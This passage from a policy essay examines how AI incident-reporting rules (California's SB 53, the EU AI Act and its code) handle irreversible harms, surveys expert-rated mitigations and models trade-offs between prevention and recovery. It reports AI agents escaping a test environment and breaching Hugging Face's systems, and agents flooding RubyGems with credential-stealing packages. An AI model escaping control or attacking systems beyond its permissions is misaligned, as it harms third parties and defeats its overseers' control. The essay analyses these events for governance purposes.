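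The law puts human extinction in the same class as an accident that kills 51 people, although extinction would exceed the threshold for deaths by a factor of 160 million. A permanent AI takeover that hurt nobody and destroyed no property would not reach the law's threshold. The law also covers only dangers from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other crimes that AI commits autonomously, and loss of control. It does not cover the slow loss of jobs and influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

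The European Union's AI Act does mention irreversibility. The Institute for Law & AI quotes its definition of a "serious incident", which is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
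- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" applies only to the item on infrastructure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that, under draft guidance the European Commission published in September 2025, a disruption is irreversible if operators can't reliably restore the service without long lead times. A disruption could therefore qualify without being permanent, for example if a power station takes months to rebuild.

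Whether a harm is irreversible can change how quickly a company must report it. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that control critical infrastructure, companies have two days to report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Death is also irreversible but has a longer deadline, presumably because a failing power grid may still be putting others in danger. Companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

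Lawmakers have a good reason to set thresholds in deaths and dollars. A company can usually tell within days whether 50 people have died, but no one could tell whether humanity would recover from an event. A company with something to hide could always claim that humanity would recover. A low threshold can also cover smaller accidents that are warning signs of larger ones.

Harm may become irreversible before anyone dies. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. SB 53 requires developers to report such a theft, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. The Institute for Law & AI considers this threshold too high and concludes that the law will often not cover an agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company.

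The EU definition has a similar gap. Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, and the company is not critical infrastructure under EU law. "Property" in the definition seems to refer to physical objects, so on a literal reading the breach was not a serious incident. OpenAI reported it to European regulators anyway. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to report also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

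California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments to the law, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the Hugging Face breach. The Institute for Law & AI wants companies to report near misses and all cases of stolen weights, autonomous cyberattacks and models getting around their developers' controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. These changes would make the law cover more of the events that might make a loss permanent, without requiring anyone to predict humanity's long-term future.

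### Measures that help against many harms

It would matter less whether officials could tell permanent harms from recoverable ones if the same precautions worked against every large harm. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 76 experts, gives some support to this idea. The experts rated whether each of 27 measures that AI companies could take would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

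Three measures stood out in all four areas: reporting incidents and sharing security information, assessing risks before deployment, and having outsiders audit models before deployment. For each measure, the table shows the lowest and highest share of experts across the four areas who agreed that it would be effective.

| Measure | Least support | Most support |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 70% | 91% |
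| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Outside audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Red lines that halt development or deployment | 51% | 78% |

At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. But Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator was in charge. The ratings also exclude cost, and experts who rated a measure effective did not necessarily recommend adopting it. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and few respondents worked in industry.

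The survey has a more serious limit as evidence about permanent loss, because its four risks did not include loss of control. The experts therefore didn't say whether incident reports would help against a system that no one could switch off. Reports can't help after human extinction, but reports of smaller failures and near misses might help prevent it.

The experts' comments suggest that the speed of a harm matters more than its permanence for choosing measures. They generally thought safety drills would work for sudden emergencies but not for slow harms such as bias or damage to democracy. Some also doubted that audits would catch risks that develop slowly. This is a problem for addressing the accumulative pathway, since an auditor who examines one model before its release is unlikely to notice that society is becoming more fragile.

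The most popular measure relies on companies to report incidents. The experts had assumed they would, but in 2026 companies did not always do so. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the unclear definition of a serious incident may be partly to blame.

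### The argument over the EU's code

Companies have limited money and staff for safety, so a list of required assessments helps determine which risks they work on. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction did not test how companies divide these resources among risks.

When the first draft of the EU's code of practice appeared in late 2024, Hugging Face complained that it gave too much space to "remote and speculative risks". In its blog post *EU AI Act* (2024), the company predicted that work on better-documented risks would get too few resources. It expected most systemic harm to come unintentionally from companies putting immature AI into essential services at enormous scale, and compared this to the CrowdStrike failure, which had caused computer outages around the world. The digital rights group CDT (2024) similarly objected that the draft favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear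 likelihood" over risks to fundamental rights that were backed by evidence.

Hugging Face repeated its complaint about the third draft, which required companies to assess four risks. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) calls cyberattacks by far the most concrete of these and loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The company wanted every risk except cyberattacks moved to an optional list, but the final code still requires companies to assess all four.

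Sixteen months later, AI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's own systems. The company was right that cyberattacks were a concrete danger. But the attack was also a loss of control under the code's definition, which includes temporary losses, so that category no longer looks like science fiction. The breach did not show that a permanent loss of control is likely. It also did not weaken the company's concern about immature AI in essential services, which could do great harm without any agent escaping.

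### Safeguards that conflict

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its other objection still deserves attention. It argued that small developers could not afford to assess risks that scientists don't yet know how to measure, so the rules might concentrate control of AI among fewer organizations. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a September 2026 paper from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes the general problem that regulation reduces some risks and creates others.

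With AI, both sets of risks may include risks of permanent harm. Suppose that when anyone can use powerful models, there is a 0.5% chance that someone causes an irrecoverable catastrophe with an engineered pathogen, and a 0.3% chance that a small group uses AI to seize power permanently. A government then restricts the models to a few approved companies.

| | Pathogen | Seizure of power | Total |
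|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Restricted access | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

With these invented numbers, a restriction that more than halves the risk from pathogens makes permanent loss slightly more likely overall. Knowing that a pathogen could cause an existential catastrophe is not enough to justify the restriction, because the restriction could also contribute to one.

Quasi-option value seems to favor restricting access first. A government can lift a restriction later, whereas no one can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. This argument holds only while the government remains free to lift the restriction. If the approved companies become powerful enough to block any change, the restriction is irreversible as well. An expiry date or an independent review would help keep it reversible.

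Money spent on preventing catastrophes can't be spent on preparing to recover from them. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, prevention lowers C, the chance of a catastrophe, and preparing for recovery lowers I, the chance that a catastrophe is permanent. Suppose C is 10%, I is 5%, and a government can afford to halve either one. If it splits the money, it can cut each by 40%, because the cheapest measures of each kind do the most good.

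| How the government spends the money | Chance of a permanent catastrophe | Chance of a recoverable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| It spends nothing | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| All on prevention | 0.25% | 4.75% |
| All on recovery | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Half on each | 0.18% | 5.82% |

Someone who cares only about permanent loss should split the money, while someone who gives equal weight to every catastrophe should spend it all on prevention, because that leaves the lowest total. The distinction therefore changes the budget in this example, though both would spend at least half on prevention.

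People disagree most about measures that help only after a collapse, such as refuges or stores of seeds and technical manuals. Backup controls for a power grid are easier to agree on, because they limit the damage from an ordinary failure and make it easier to stop relying on an AI system. Neither kind of measure would do much to reduce N, the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe. If people could lose their influence while the economy boomed, they would need laws that kept power widely spread, and restricting AI to a few companies could make that harder.
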